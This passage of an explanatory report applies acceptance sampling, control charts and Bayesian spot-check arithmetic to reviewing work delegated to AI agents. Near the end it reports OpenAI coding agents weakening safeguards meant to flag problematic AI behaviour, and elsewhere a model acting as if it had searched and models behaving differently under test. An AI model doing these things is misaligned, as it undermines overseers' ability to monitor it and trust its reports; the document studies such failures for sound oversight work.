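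The mixed supply shows why the conditions matter. Suppose each batch contains 1,000 items, a perfect check costs $1 per item and a missed error costs $25, so the break-even error rate is 4%. The average error rate is 1.9%, so a buyer who applies the rule to the average would check nothing. But after finding three errors in a sample of 50, the buyer should expect 6% of the remaining items to be wrong, which makes checking them all worthwhile. Checking the rest is not worthwhile if the sample contains two errors or fewer. The table below gives each policy's average cost per batch.

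| Policy | Steady 1.9% process | Mixed supply |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $475 | $475 |
| Check 50 items, then the rest if three or more are wrong | $536 | $384 |
| Check everything | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Sampling adds $61 to the cost of each batch from the steady process, as Deming's argument predicts, but saves $91 per batch with the mixed supply. A buyer who knew in advance which of the mixed batches were bad could reduce the cost to $325, so sampling achieves about 60% of the possible saving. Statisticians knew how to design such plans long before *Out of the Crisis*. *Single Sampling Inspection Plans with Specified Acceptance Probability and Minimum Average Costs*, a University of Copenhagen report from the 1960s, looked for the cheapest plan when batches come from a mixture of two quality levels.

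The same figures apply to the first batch from a new supplier whose process is perfectly steady. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 90% chance that the supplier's error rate is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The machine makes errors independently of one another, but the buyer can still learn from the sample which rate is the true one. After a few batches the buyer will be almost certain, and from then on the all-or-none rule gives the cheapest policy.

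A process can also change without warning. Suppose a machine breaks about once in every 10,000 items and then makes only defective items until someone notices. Each check costs $1 and each defective item costs $5. Checking one item in every 63 costs about $160 per 10,000 items, and the machine makes about 32 defective items before a check finds one, which costs another $160. Checking every item would cost about $10,000, and with no checks the machine would keep making defective items indefinitely. The best policy is to check some of the items, because the buyer can infer something from each check about the items on either side of it.

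Kelly, Hamada and colleagues studied a case of this kind, in which inspectors who find a defective item work back through the items made before it until they reach a good one. This shows when the process went wrong. More frequent routine checks shorten the search but cost more.

Puntel (1995), in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, raised more practical objections while advising a maker of car air-conditioning compressors. The company has to inspect items to estimate p before it can apply the rule, and again from time to time, because p may change. The amount of inspection needed depends on the break-even error rate. By the rule of three, the television manufacturer would need about 300 clean tests to be 95% confident that p was below its break-even rate of 1%. The department store, with a break-even rate of one in 2,000, would need about 6,000.

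Puntel also pointed out that the costs are hard to estimate because the figures come from several departments. Analysts who count slightly different costs can reach opposite answers, and those without good figures may be tempted to overestimate k2, which leads companies to check everything.

One of Deming's own examples is sensitive to the cost of finding a fault late. A car maker pays $20 to test an engine before it joins the drive train, and a fault found later costs an extra $960, so testing breaks even when one engine in 48 is faulty. Deming advised the company to keep testing every engine if 2% failed, but by his formula the tests would then cost 80 cents more per engine than they saved. That loss is negligible, but if the extra cost were only $500, the company would lose an average of $10 per engine tested at the same failure rate.

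Deming wanted companies that stopped routine checks to keep watching their suppliers. In a memorandum to a company that made 20,000 coated rods a week, he noted that about 1% of the unfinished rods it received were defective. He calculated that checking every incoming rod would cost about 7 cents per rod, compared with 15 cents for letting the bad ones through. He advised the company to plot the share of defective rods in each incoming batch on a control chart and exchange charts with the supplier. If the rate fell to one in 300, the company could stop checking incoming rods and rely on the test of the finished product. SPC for Excel adds that even when the rule calls for no inspection, a buyer still has to inspect often enough to know that the supplier's process is in statistical control.

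Deming and his critics disagree less about the mathematics than about how often real supplies meet the conditions. A buyer with a long, stable control chart for a supplier has good reason to follow the rule. Most buyers don't have such a chart for every part, and for the parts without one, a sampling plan can be a sensible defence, even though a chart would be better. Puntel noted that carriers sometimes damage goods in transit, which a chart kept at the supplier's factory would not reveal.

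In 1985 Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems and inspection technology, tested the rule against several cases from manufacturing. The cases followed the rule, and where it called for 100% inspection, the inspection saved money. Deming wanted companies to improve such processes until they could stop inspecting. In several cases people had not managed this over a long period, and 100% inspection remained necessary indefinitely. The examples are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that a company can follow Deming's rule for years and still need inspectors.

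### Questions about this batch and questions about the process

Deming thought that many mistakes in statistics came from confusing two kinds of study. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, he called a study *enumerative* if its purpose is to decide what to do with the material being studied, and *analytic* if its purpose is to improve the process that will produce more of it. Sampling a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it is enumerative, while comparing two varieties of wheat to decide which to plant next year is analytic.

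Deming called a problem enumerative if checking every item would settle it, and analytic if it wouldn't. If a company checks all 1,000 invoices from March and finds 20 wrong, it knows that March's error rate was 2%, apart from any mistakes in the checking, but it doesn't know April's. Even if the process was steady, 20 errors in 1,000 are compatible with an underlying rate from about 1.2% to 3.1%. If a new clerk starts in April, the rate could be outside that range.

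In an enumerative study, a larger random sample can reduce the sampling error to any desired level. In an analytic study, a larger sample gives a better estimate of how the process behaved under past conditions, but those exact conditions will never return. Deming concluded that nobody can calculate the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic study from the data alone.

The order of the results also matters more in an analytic study, because it can point to a cause. An average doesn't show that order, so March's error rate is 2% whether the 20 wrong invoices are scattered through the month or all come from the last two days. Deming therefore preferred a simple plot of results over time to elaborate calculations that discard the order.

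The distinction also answers Puntel's objection that Mood's theorem might count against control charts as much as against acceptance sampling, since both use samples. The theorem assumes a known, constant p, but people use a control chart to find out whether p is constant and what it is. Barnett showed that for this purpose it makes no difference whether an inspector samples from finished batches or straight from the process. If the process is steady, the number of errors in the sample follows the same binomial formula either way.

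Random selection also has a different role in each kind of study. Deming thought an error rate estimated from hand-picked accounts was worth no more than the reputation of the person who signed the report. Yet he acknowledged that scientists had learned much of what they know from places chosen for convenience, such as the experimental farm at Rothamsted in England. Researchers there can show that two treatments differ under those conditions by assigning them to plots at random. They still need to understand soils and weather to judge whether the difference will hold on another farm.

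An airline wrote to Deming that nine of its new aircraft would have 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before they entered service. He asked how past tests could cover every condition the aircraft would meet in the future. He decided that in his own work he would make the engineers state in advance the range of stresses they would test, and tell them the results were valid only within that range.

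Deming was willing to rely on past data when someone had good reason to think conditions would stay similar. At a railway that hauled iron ore pellets, two years of tests showed little connection between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of pellets per car. The engineers and accountants were confident this would stay true for the next year or two, so the company could use the result. Deming noted that statistical theory could not have predicted it.

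## What can sampled review show about work delegated to AI?

Reviewing a random sample of an AI system's work can give good evidence that errors were uncommon in the work the sample came from. It gives much weaker evidence that any one long document is free of errors, and very little evidence about rare serious errors. The evidence also goes out of date when the model or the tasks change, which may happen without the user knowing.

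### Items, batches and errors in AI work

An *agent* is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. If an agent spends an hour changing a program, a reviewer could count each changed line, each file, or the whole job as an item. It usually makes sense for the item to be the smallest piece of work that somebody will accept or rely on as a unit. In software this is often a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that other people can review before it becomes part of the main program. In customer service it is a whole conversation, because a reply can look fine by itself but contradict what the agent promised earlier. With a report, the item can be the whole report or each factual claim.

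The error rate depends on whether reviewers count wrong claims or reports that contain any. If 1% of an agent's claims are wrong, independently of one another, and each report contains 40 claims, about 33% of the reports contain at least one wrong claim (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

Some work can only be judged in larger units. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors select pieces of research at AI companies and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. The unit they sample is a *contribution*, such as a finished experiment or a change in how a company trains its models. A contribution is defined by its purpose and effect, so a single one may take hundreds of agent runs. A reviewer who sampled individual runs could find each one sensible and miss that the experiment as a whole tested the wrong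 thing.

A batch is a set of tasks that the same model did with the same instructions and tools. If a company rewrites the instructions on the 20th, that month's work contains two batches.

Reviewers also need to agree on what an error is before they start. Code can pass every test and still do something the customer didn't ask for, and a report can cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that counting borderline cases as failures raises the failure rate for the same outputs. A company that changes its definition in June therefore can't compare June's failure rate with May's. Models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them, so the sample should come from real work the model has already finished.

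### How companies check their agents

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents and surveyed people working on 86 agents that were in use or on trial. Of the 31 survey respondents who said how they evaluate their agents, 74% had people check the outputs, 52% used an AI judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many used more than one method. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no standard set of test tasks with known answers, and relied on methods such as user feedback and comparisons between versions.

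Most teams also limited how long their agents worked alone, and in 68% of cases the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Feedback could still be slow. One team, whose agent helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment, learns about some errors only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

The researchers collected these figures between April and November 2025 from teams that agreed to take part, many of them from the researchers' own networks. Agents have become much more capable since then, so the limit of ten steps in particular may be out of date.

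The interviewed teams that used an AI judge all combined it with human review. The judge scored its confidence in each response. Experts reviewed the responses with low confidence scores, and people checked a random sample of those with high scores.

The random share mostly turns up good work, but it is the only part of this arrangement that can reveal a new kind of error that the judge doesn't notice. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a month, and the judge sends 1,000 of them to experts. Of the other 9,000, 1% are wrong. Then a new kind of error triples that rate, from 90 errors a month to 270, and none of the new errors reach the experts. A random check of 200 of the 9,000 would contain about two errors in a normal month and six after the change. If the team investigates whenever it finds five or more, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a normal month and a 72% chance of noticing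 the change in the first month.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes a similar argument about companies that let an automated score decide which product changes to release. These companies measure the real effect only of the changes they still test in a live experiment. If high scores stop leading to better results for customers, the data from those experiments can look exactly as before. The paper proposes also testing a random fraction of the changes that would otherwise be released without an experiment.

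### What a clean spot check is worth

A reviewer with a long AI-written document may have time to check only a few of its claims. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) works out how much confidence the reviewer should have in the whole document if those claims are right.

In their model, the document has n claims and the reviewer checks b of them at random. A sound document has no wrong claims, so it always passes. An unsound one has f wrong claims, and it passes only if the reviewer happens to pick none of them. The probability of that is the hypergeometric formula with zero errors found:

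q = C(n − f, b) ÷ C(n, b)

Let s be the chance that the document is sound, as the reviewer sees it before checking anything. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a document which passed is sound is

s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × q)

Bańka and Chudziak use *predictive value of a pass* for the share of passed documents that are sound. Suppose a reviewer checks five claims in each of 1,000 ten-claim documents and passes a document if all five are right. Half the documents are sound, and the other half have two wrong claims each. Of the 252 ways to choose five claims from ten, 56 avoid both wrong ones, so 22% of the unsound documents pass. The reviewer therefore passes 500 sound documents and 111 unsound ones, and the predictive value of a pass is 500 out of 611, or 82%.

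If the documents have 80 claims each, still with two wrong in the unsound ones, then 88% of the unsound documents pass. Of the 939 documents that pass, 500 (53%) are sound. The share was 50% before the check, so the reviewer has learned almost nothing. More documents pass than when they were shorter (94% instead of 61%), which could easily look like an improvement.

| Claims in the document | Unsound documents that pass five checks | Chance that a passed document is sound | Checks needed to raise it to 80% | Checks needed to raise it to 90% |
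|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 | 53 |

Whether 82% is enough depends on how much good publishing a sound document would do (V) and how much harm publishing an unsound one would do (L). The reviewer should publish when the chance that the document is sound is at least L ÷ (V + L). If the harm is four times the good, the threshold is 80%. After five checks, only the ten-claim document reaches it.

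Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on documents built from claims in FEVEROUS, a collection of statements that people have already checked against evidence. For each setting, they made 1,000 sound and 1,000 unsound documents and simulated 20 checks of each document. The value of a pass fell from 0.820 to 0.532, almost exactly as the formula predicts. This confirms the arithmetic, but it isn't evidence about real AI-written documents, because the simulated reviewer used the collection's labels and so made no mistakes.

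The model assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong claim, picks claims at random, and starts out thinking that the document is as likely to be sound as not. It also assumes that all errors matter equally and that the reviewer knows how many an unsound document would have. If the reviewer instead catches only 80% of the wrong claims checked, the chance that a ten-claim document that passes is sound drops from 82% to about 75%. If 90% of documents are sound to begin with, passing five checks raises that chance to 98% for a document with ten claims, but only to 91% for one with 80, a gain of one percentage point.

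The most questionable assumption is that a longer document has no more errors than a short one. This assumption also explains why document size matters so much here, when batch size hardly mattered in acceptance sampling. A buyer usually wants to know whether the error rate is too high, but in this model the number of errors stays at two, so the error rate falls from 20% to 2.5% as the document grows. When Bańka and Chudziak instead kept wrong claims at a fifth of all claims, the value of a pass fell only from 82% to 76%.

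But a longer document is also less likely to be entirely right before any checking. Suppose every claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A ten-claim document is entirely right 90% of the time and an 80-claim document 45% of the time. Five clean checks raise these probabilities to 95% and 47%. By Mood's theorem, the checks give no information about the other 75 claims in the longer document. A reader who needs every claim to be right is therefore better off asking for a shorter document or checking most of it. A reader who can accept one wrong claim in 100 has less reason to worry about length.

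### Updates, changing tasks and repeated faults

The textbook model of sampling treats the error rate as fixed and the errors as independent. AI work can break both assumptions.

A company that uses an AI model over the internet doesn't control when the model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers update the model, its safety rules and the computers that run it without changing the address that customers' software connects to. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies of such changes. In one, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that a provider's published test results may then describe a different system from the one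 people are using.

A newer model can also break a workflow that people have built around an older model's behavior. For this reason, one of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had to keep old models running alongside new ones.

If a reviewer makes 300 checks spread evenly over a month and the model changes on the 20th, only about 100 of them apply to the new version. If all 300 were clean, the upper limit on the new version's error rate is 3%, not 1%. This is easy to miss if the monthly report gives only the total.

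An agent's error rate can change because its tasks change, even if the model doesn't. Suppose an agent gets 5% of complicated requests wrong and 0.5% of simple ones. If complicated requests grow from 10% of the work to 40%, the overall error rate rises from just under 1% to 2.3%, although the agent is no worse at either kind. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during that time, so users' requests may explain only part of the variation.

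The third difficulty is that software repeats its mistakes. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to clear the model's older reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026), a bug made this happen at every later turn instead of just once, so Claude seemed "forgetful and repetitive" for the rest of the session. Anthropic reported that the change had got past several human and automated code reviews, as well as tests.

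It was one of three unrelated changes that spring. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, and users reported very different symptoms. A reviewer who read one session from start to finish could have met the same fault dozens of times or found nothing, depending on whether that session was affected.

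### What 300 related tasks are worth

Related tasks provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work in 1965. If a sample consists of groups of m tasks each, the design effect is approximately

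1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. It is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if each group's results are either all correct or all wrong. Deming used the same arithmetic for inspectors whose results were slightly correlated.

Suppose a reviewer picks 30 sessions at random and checks ten tasks in each, and errors within a session have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 tasks give about as much information as 300 ÷ 5.5, or 55, independent ones. If all 300 are right, the upper limit on the error rate is about 5.5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent tasks would give.

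The 55 is only an approximation, because it matches the two samples on one measure of precision. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) warns that a data set doesn't have a single effective size. In one of its experiments, 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating the middle of a distribution and about 621 for estimating a point near the top.

Researchers have measured correlations both below and above 0.5 among AI models' answers. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 answers, 20 for each prompt, and found a correlation of 0.26, which made them equivalent to about 407 independent answers. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested models on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions based on each rule. The correlation was about 0.9, so each model's answers were equivalent to only about 130 independent ones, and the margin of error on its score grew from 1.2 percentage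 points to 7.5. Both cases involve unusually similar questions, so a company would have to estimate the correlation in its own work, which it can do once reviewers have found errors in several groups.

The easiest way to avoid the problem is to check one task from each of 300 sessions. A simple random draw from all the month's tasks also works, because it mixes tasks from different sessions.

Repeated faults also make the next month's errors harder to predict. Suppose 100 of this month's 10,000 tasks were wrong. If the errors were unrelated, there will probably be about 100 more next month. If one fault caused them all, there could be none or several hundred. Reviewers should therefore record the kinds of error they find as well as the number. But someone who finds one example of a repeated fault can search for the others.

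Clustering also affects the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. They calculate that if people would fail to explain 25% of contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. At a 5% failure rate, the same chance requires 90 audits. Both calculations assume that failures are independent. But a team that has stopped reading what its agents produce would probably fail on most of its contributions, and 17 audits of a few teams could easily miss that team, so auditors need to spread their audits across teams.

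### Forecasting behaviour too rare to sample

Kaur calculates that a clean test shows little about rare failures. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps distinguish the two lower rates. Kaur concludes that existing test sets are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

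Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for a way to get more out of a small test. An AI model can answer the same request differently each time. A request that gets a safe answer today may have a 1% chance of getting a dangerous one, and a single try will usually hide this. Their method has four steps:

1. For each request in a test set, estimate the chance that the model will show the unwanted behaviour, either by asking many times or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs.
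2. Pick out the ten requests with the highest chances.
3. Fit a curve to show how the highest chance grows as the number of requests increases.
4. Extend the curve to the number of requests expected in real use.

The curve is a straight line when the number of requests and the negative logarithm of the chance are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% each have at least a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, and the top 0.1% have at least a 1% chance. The negative natural logarithms of these chances are 6.9 and 4.6, so the figure falls by a third when the share of requests is ten times smaller. If it keeps falling at that rate, it reaches 3.1 for the worst request in 10,000 and 2.0 for the worst in 100,000, which correspond to chances of about 5% and 13%. A developer who had never seen the behaviour in ordinary testing would then have good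 reason to expect it in use.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the truth. That is impressive for such a small test, but the margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true risk of 0.1% or 10%. Across all their tests of the worst request, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten requests happen to rank highest.

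The larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the small ones, and both always came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when real users make different requests from those in the test, as people trying to misuse a model will.

Later methods estimate the rare probability directly. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. To find out how often a model produces an extremely long answer, they might find the length that one answer in ten exceeds, then generate similar prompts and find the length that one in ten of the new answers exceeds, and so on. Four such steps reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. The method needs as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the researchers warn that the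 results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats such direct estimates as a complement to the work of Jones and colleagues, since they could supply the probabilities its forecasts start from.

Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, started instead from users' past ChatGPT conversations. They removed the last answer from each, had a new model write its own, and counted how often it misbehaved. This gave them a forecast, which they compared with the model's behaviour after release. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts beat the assumption that nothing would change for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but were no better on the overall score. They did better on larger changes, which matter more, beating that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

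The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between their test environment and the live one. They also acknowledge that a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10% by the usual formula.

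These methods mainly suit developers, who can run the same request thousands of times and have software grade the answers. An office that reviews a few hundred tasks by hand can apply the idea on a small scale by running its most dangerous kinds of request many times where they can't do damage.

### What a stable revert rate shows

Many companies count the errors discovered later instead of reviewing a random sample. In software, one such measure is the *revert rate*, the share of changes that undo an earlier change.

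*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its pull requests per engineer with AI. By April 2026, pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%. The revert rate fell slightly over the same period.

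The company's figures are compatible with the most hopeful reading, which is that the lost human reviews weren't catching many problems, or that the AI reviewers were catching them instead. He and colleagues also looked at whether developers had to repair their AI-written code soon after it went in. Developers were more likely to make a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change than after other changes, but they were also more likely to add a new feature, by almost the same margin. So they seem to have been busier in general, not specifically with repairs.

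But a revert happens only if somebody notices the error and decides to undo the change. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and people notice and revert half of those, so the revert rate is 2%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% and people look less closely and revert only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%, but the share of changes that are faulty and stay in the program has risen from 2% to 6%. Because the company was also making three times as many changes, the number of faulty changes left in the program would be nine times as high.

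He and colleagues treat the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and say that revert rates miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. That seems right, because a disastrous fall in quality would probably have shown up in the reverts, but a gradual one might not have.

Thin review isn't unique to this company. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line of code as the output grew. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) covers studies with mixed results. One found that many AI-written pull requests get no review, while another, of 278,790 review conversations, found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code.

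A company could answer the question for itself by having experienced engineers thoroughly review 150 randomly chosen accepted changes each quarter, whether or not anyone has complained about them. If the engineers recognise every fault, they should find about six faulty changes when the rate is 4% and about 12 when it is 8%. A single quarter's count could be misleading, but a steady rise over a year would be hard to dismiss.

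### A monthly review plan

Suppose an office delegates 10,000 tasks a month to an AI agent and has time to check 700. It decides in advance which tasks are high-stakes, such as large payments, data deletions and letters to regulators. A person checks all 400 of these before they take effect. After the other 9,600 are finished, reviewers check 300 chosen at random from different sessions. The office has planted errors in earlier work and knows that its reviewers catch about 80% of them.

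If the reviewers find nothing wrong among the 300 tasks, the upper limit on the error rate, by the rule of three, is 3 ÷ (300 × 0.8) = 1.25%, or 120 of the 9,600 tasks. The actual number could well be zero, but the sample can't rule out 120. The next table estimates the number of wrong tasks if the reviewers do find some. Its ranges treat the 80% catch rate as exact.

| Errors found among the 300 | Best estimate of wrong tasks among the 9,600 | 95% range |
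|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | up to 120 |
| 1 | 40 | 1 to 220 |
| 3 | 120 | 25 to 350 |
| 6 | 240 | 90 to 520 |

The 400 high-stakes tasks have no sampling risk, but reviewers still miss one in five of the errors in them. If they find 16, there were probably about 20, of which they missed about four. If they find none, there could still be one, because they would miss a single error 20% of the time. They would miss two only 4% of the time, if their misses are independent. So a clean check of the 400 is far stronger evidence than a clean check of the 300. For the few tasks where even one missed error would be a disaster, the office could add a second check of a different kind.

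As in the earlier office example, the plan depends on sorting the tasks correctly. A serious error among the 9,600 has only a 2.5% chance of being both sampled and recognised, so reviewers should also ask whether each of the 300 sampled tasks belonged among the 400. Finding even one that did is a reason to rewrite the sorting rule. If they find none, up to about 96 high-stakes tasks could still be among the 9,600.

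How the office draws the 300 tasks also matters. If reviewers save time by reading ten related tasks in each of 30 sessions, the sample could again provide only as much information as about 55 tasks drawn independently. Even if reviewers found no errors, the error rate could then be as high as nearly 7%, or about 650 wrong tasks.

The office can combine results from different months. After 12 clean months it has checked 3,600 ordinary tasks, and the upper limit falls to about 0.1%, or ten tasks a month. This holds only if the model, the instructions and the mix of tasks have stayed much the same.

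## How can the process that produces AI work be made more reliable?

People who delegate work to an AI agent can make the results more reliable by measuring how often it succeeds at each kind of task, finding out why it fails and changing the conditions it works under. Most can't change the model, but they can choose its tasks, instructions, tools and permissions, and add automatic tests that its output must pass. They still need to sample the work to find the causes of errors and check whether a fix has helped.

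### Measuring capability task by task

Process capability, the quality that a stable process can deliver, varies widely with the kind of work an agent does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish researchers' tasks without anyone stepping in. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. They also did worse on longer tasks. In October, they finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

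Sampling can't make a process with rates like these reliable. Suppose every failure produces work that looks finished, and reviewers catch and discard 80% of the failures they examine. The table shows what share of the remaining work would be wrong.

| Reviewers check | Monitoring (79% success) | Model-running code (25% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 75% |
| A fifth of the work | 18% | 72% |
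| Everything | 5% | 38% |

More than a third of the accepted code would be wrong even if every item were checked, because three-quarters of the code was wrong before checking. The actual share is probably lower, since some failures are obvious, such as an agent that gets stuck and stops.

An overall average would describe neither kind of work, and it would change whenever researchers delegated a different mix of tasks. OpenAI reports that success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March, but similarly warns that researchers may have changed what they delegated.

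The best-known measure of what agents can do is the *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page maintained by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines an agent's 50% horizon as the length of task at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. A manager who delegates tasks of that length should therefore expect about half of them to fail.

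The time horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. METR's figures for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). If the same curve continued, the horizon at 99% would be about 30 seconds. That extrapolation is unreliable because the curve isn't smooth. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks.

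An AI with a 50% success rate can also have very different odds on different tasks. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. With METR's pattern, and even odds on the mixed third, the figure would be only about 66%. Retrying is therefore a poor remedy for a task in the failing third, which somebody has to change or give to a person.

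Test tasks may also be easier than ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, projected from benchmark scores that the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by September. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the horizon for real work inside OpenAI, which implies a real horizon of about 12 minutes. The ratio depends on converting one benchmark into another and on which tasks the researchers chose to delegate, some of which may have been impossible. Even if the ratio is ten times too high, the real horizon would be about two hours. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

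So an office has to measure its own tasks, one kind at a time. Checking 50 outputs for each kind of task gives a rough first estimate. If 40 of the 50 are right, the success rate is probably between 66% and 90%, which is precise enough to tell a task like monitoring from one like writing model-running code.

### A control chart for an agent

Suppose an agent that handles refunds has had a steady error rate of 4% for 20 weeks, and reviewers check 200 randomly chosen refunds a week. They expect eight errors a week on average. The standard deviation of the weekly error rate is

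√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 200) = 1.39 percentage points

The upper control limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 4% + 4.2% = 8.2%. In a sample of 200, that is just over 16 errors.

Chance alone would produce 12 or more errors in about 11% of weeks, or five or six times a year, so a week with 12 errors doesn't justify a special search for a cause. It would produce 17 or more only about once in six years, so a week with 17 does.

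After the week with 17 errors, the reviewers should ask what was different that week. They might find that nine of the errors came from one shop, which had changed its order form on Tuesday. The fix would be to correct the form or teach the agent to read it. Rewriting the agent's instructions for every shop would be a mistake, since it could cause new errors in work that was going well.

After the week with 12 errors, the reviewers should sort all the errors from a longer period by cause, because studying those 12 alone would be much less useful. Ten ordinary weeks would provide about 80 errors, which might look like this.

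| Cause | Errors | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The customer gave no order number and the agent guessed | 36 | Tell the agent to ask, and block refunds without a number |
| The agent used an old refund policy | 20 | Remove old policies from the files it can open |
| The refund was larger than the payment | 14 | Compare the two amounts automatically |
| Other causes | 10 | Keep recording them |

If the first repair removes all 36 errors of its kind, the error rate falls to 2.2%, which no amount of extra checking would achieve.

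The chart is slow to detect small changes. If the error rate doubled to 8%, the office would wait a little over two weeks on average for a point above the limit, but if it rose only to 6%, the wait would be about ten weeks. To help catch small changes, the office can also investigate when the count is above average for eight weeks in a row, which would happen by chance less than 0.1% of the time in any given eight weeks.

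A week with very few errors can also be a warning, because the chart includes only the errors that people recognise. At a 4% error rate, the chance of finding no errors in 200 checks is about 1 in 3,500. The agent may have improved, but the office should first check whether a new or tired reviewer has been approving everything.

### Clearer instructions and narrower permissions

The best evidence that clearer specifications help comes from the experiments on AI teams by Srinivasan and colleagues, in which a written safety specification and a named safety lead helped more reliably than extra reviewers. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, but this is weaker evidence because messy tasks may be harder for other reasons and might stay hard even when written out clearly.

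Permissions matter because an agent can still disregard a clear instruction. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* cites an incident report in which OpenAI said two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent without permission to edit the monitoring code could not have changed it directly. The problem is not confined to one company. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* describes a test of 12 models over 53,100 runs, with safety failures in 15.7% of attempts.

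Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, studied how developers restrict and test their agents. The researchers selected 157 agent projects from GitHub, a code-sharing site, that at least 100 users had starred. Each project let an AI model act, for example by editing files or controlling a browser. Reviewers read the code, settings, tests and documentation, and recorded where the agent could act, what limited it, what the developers tested and how an ordinary action might lead to harm.

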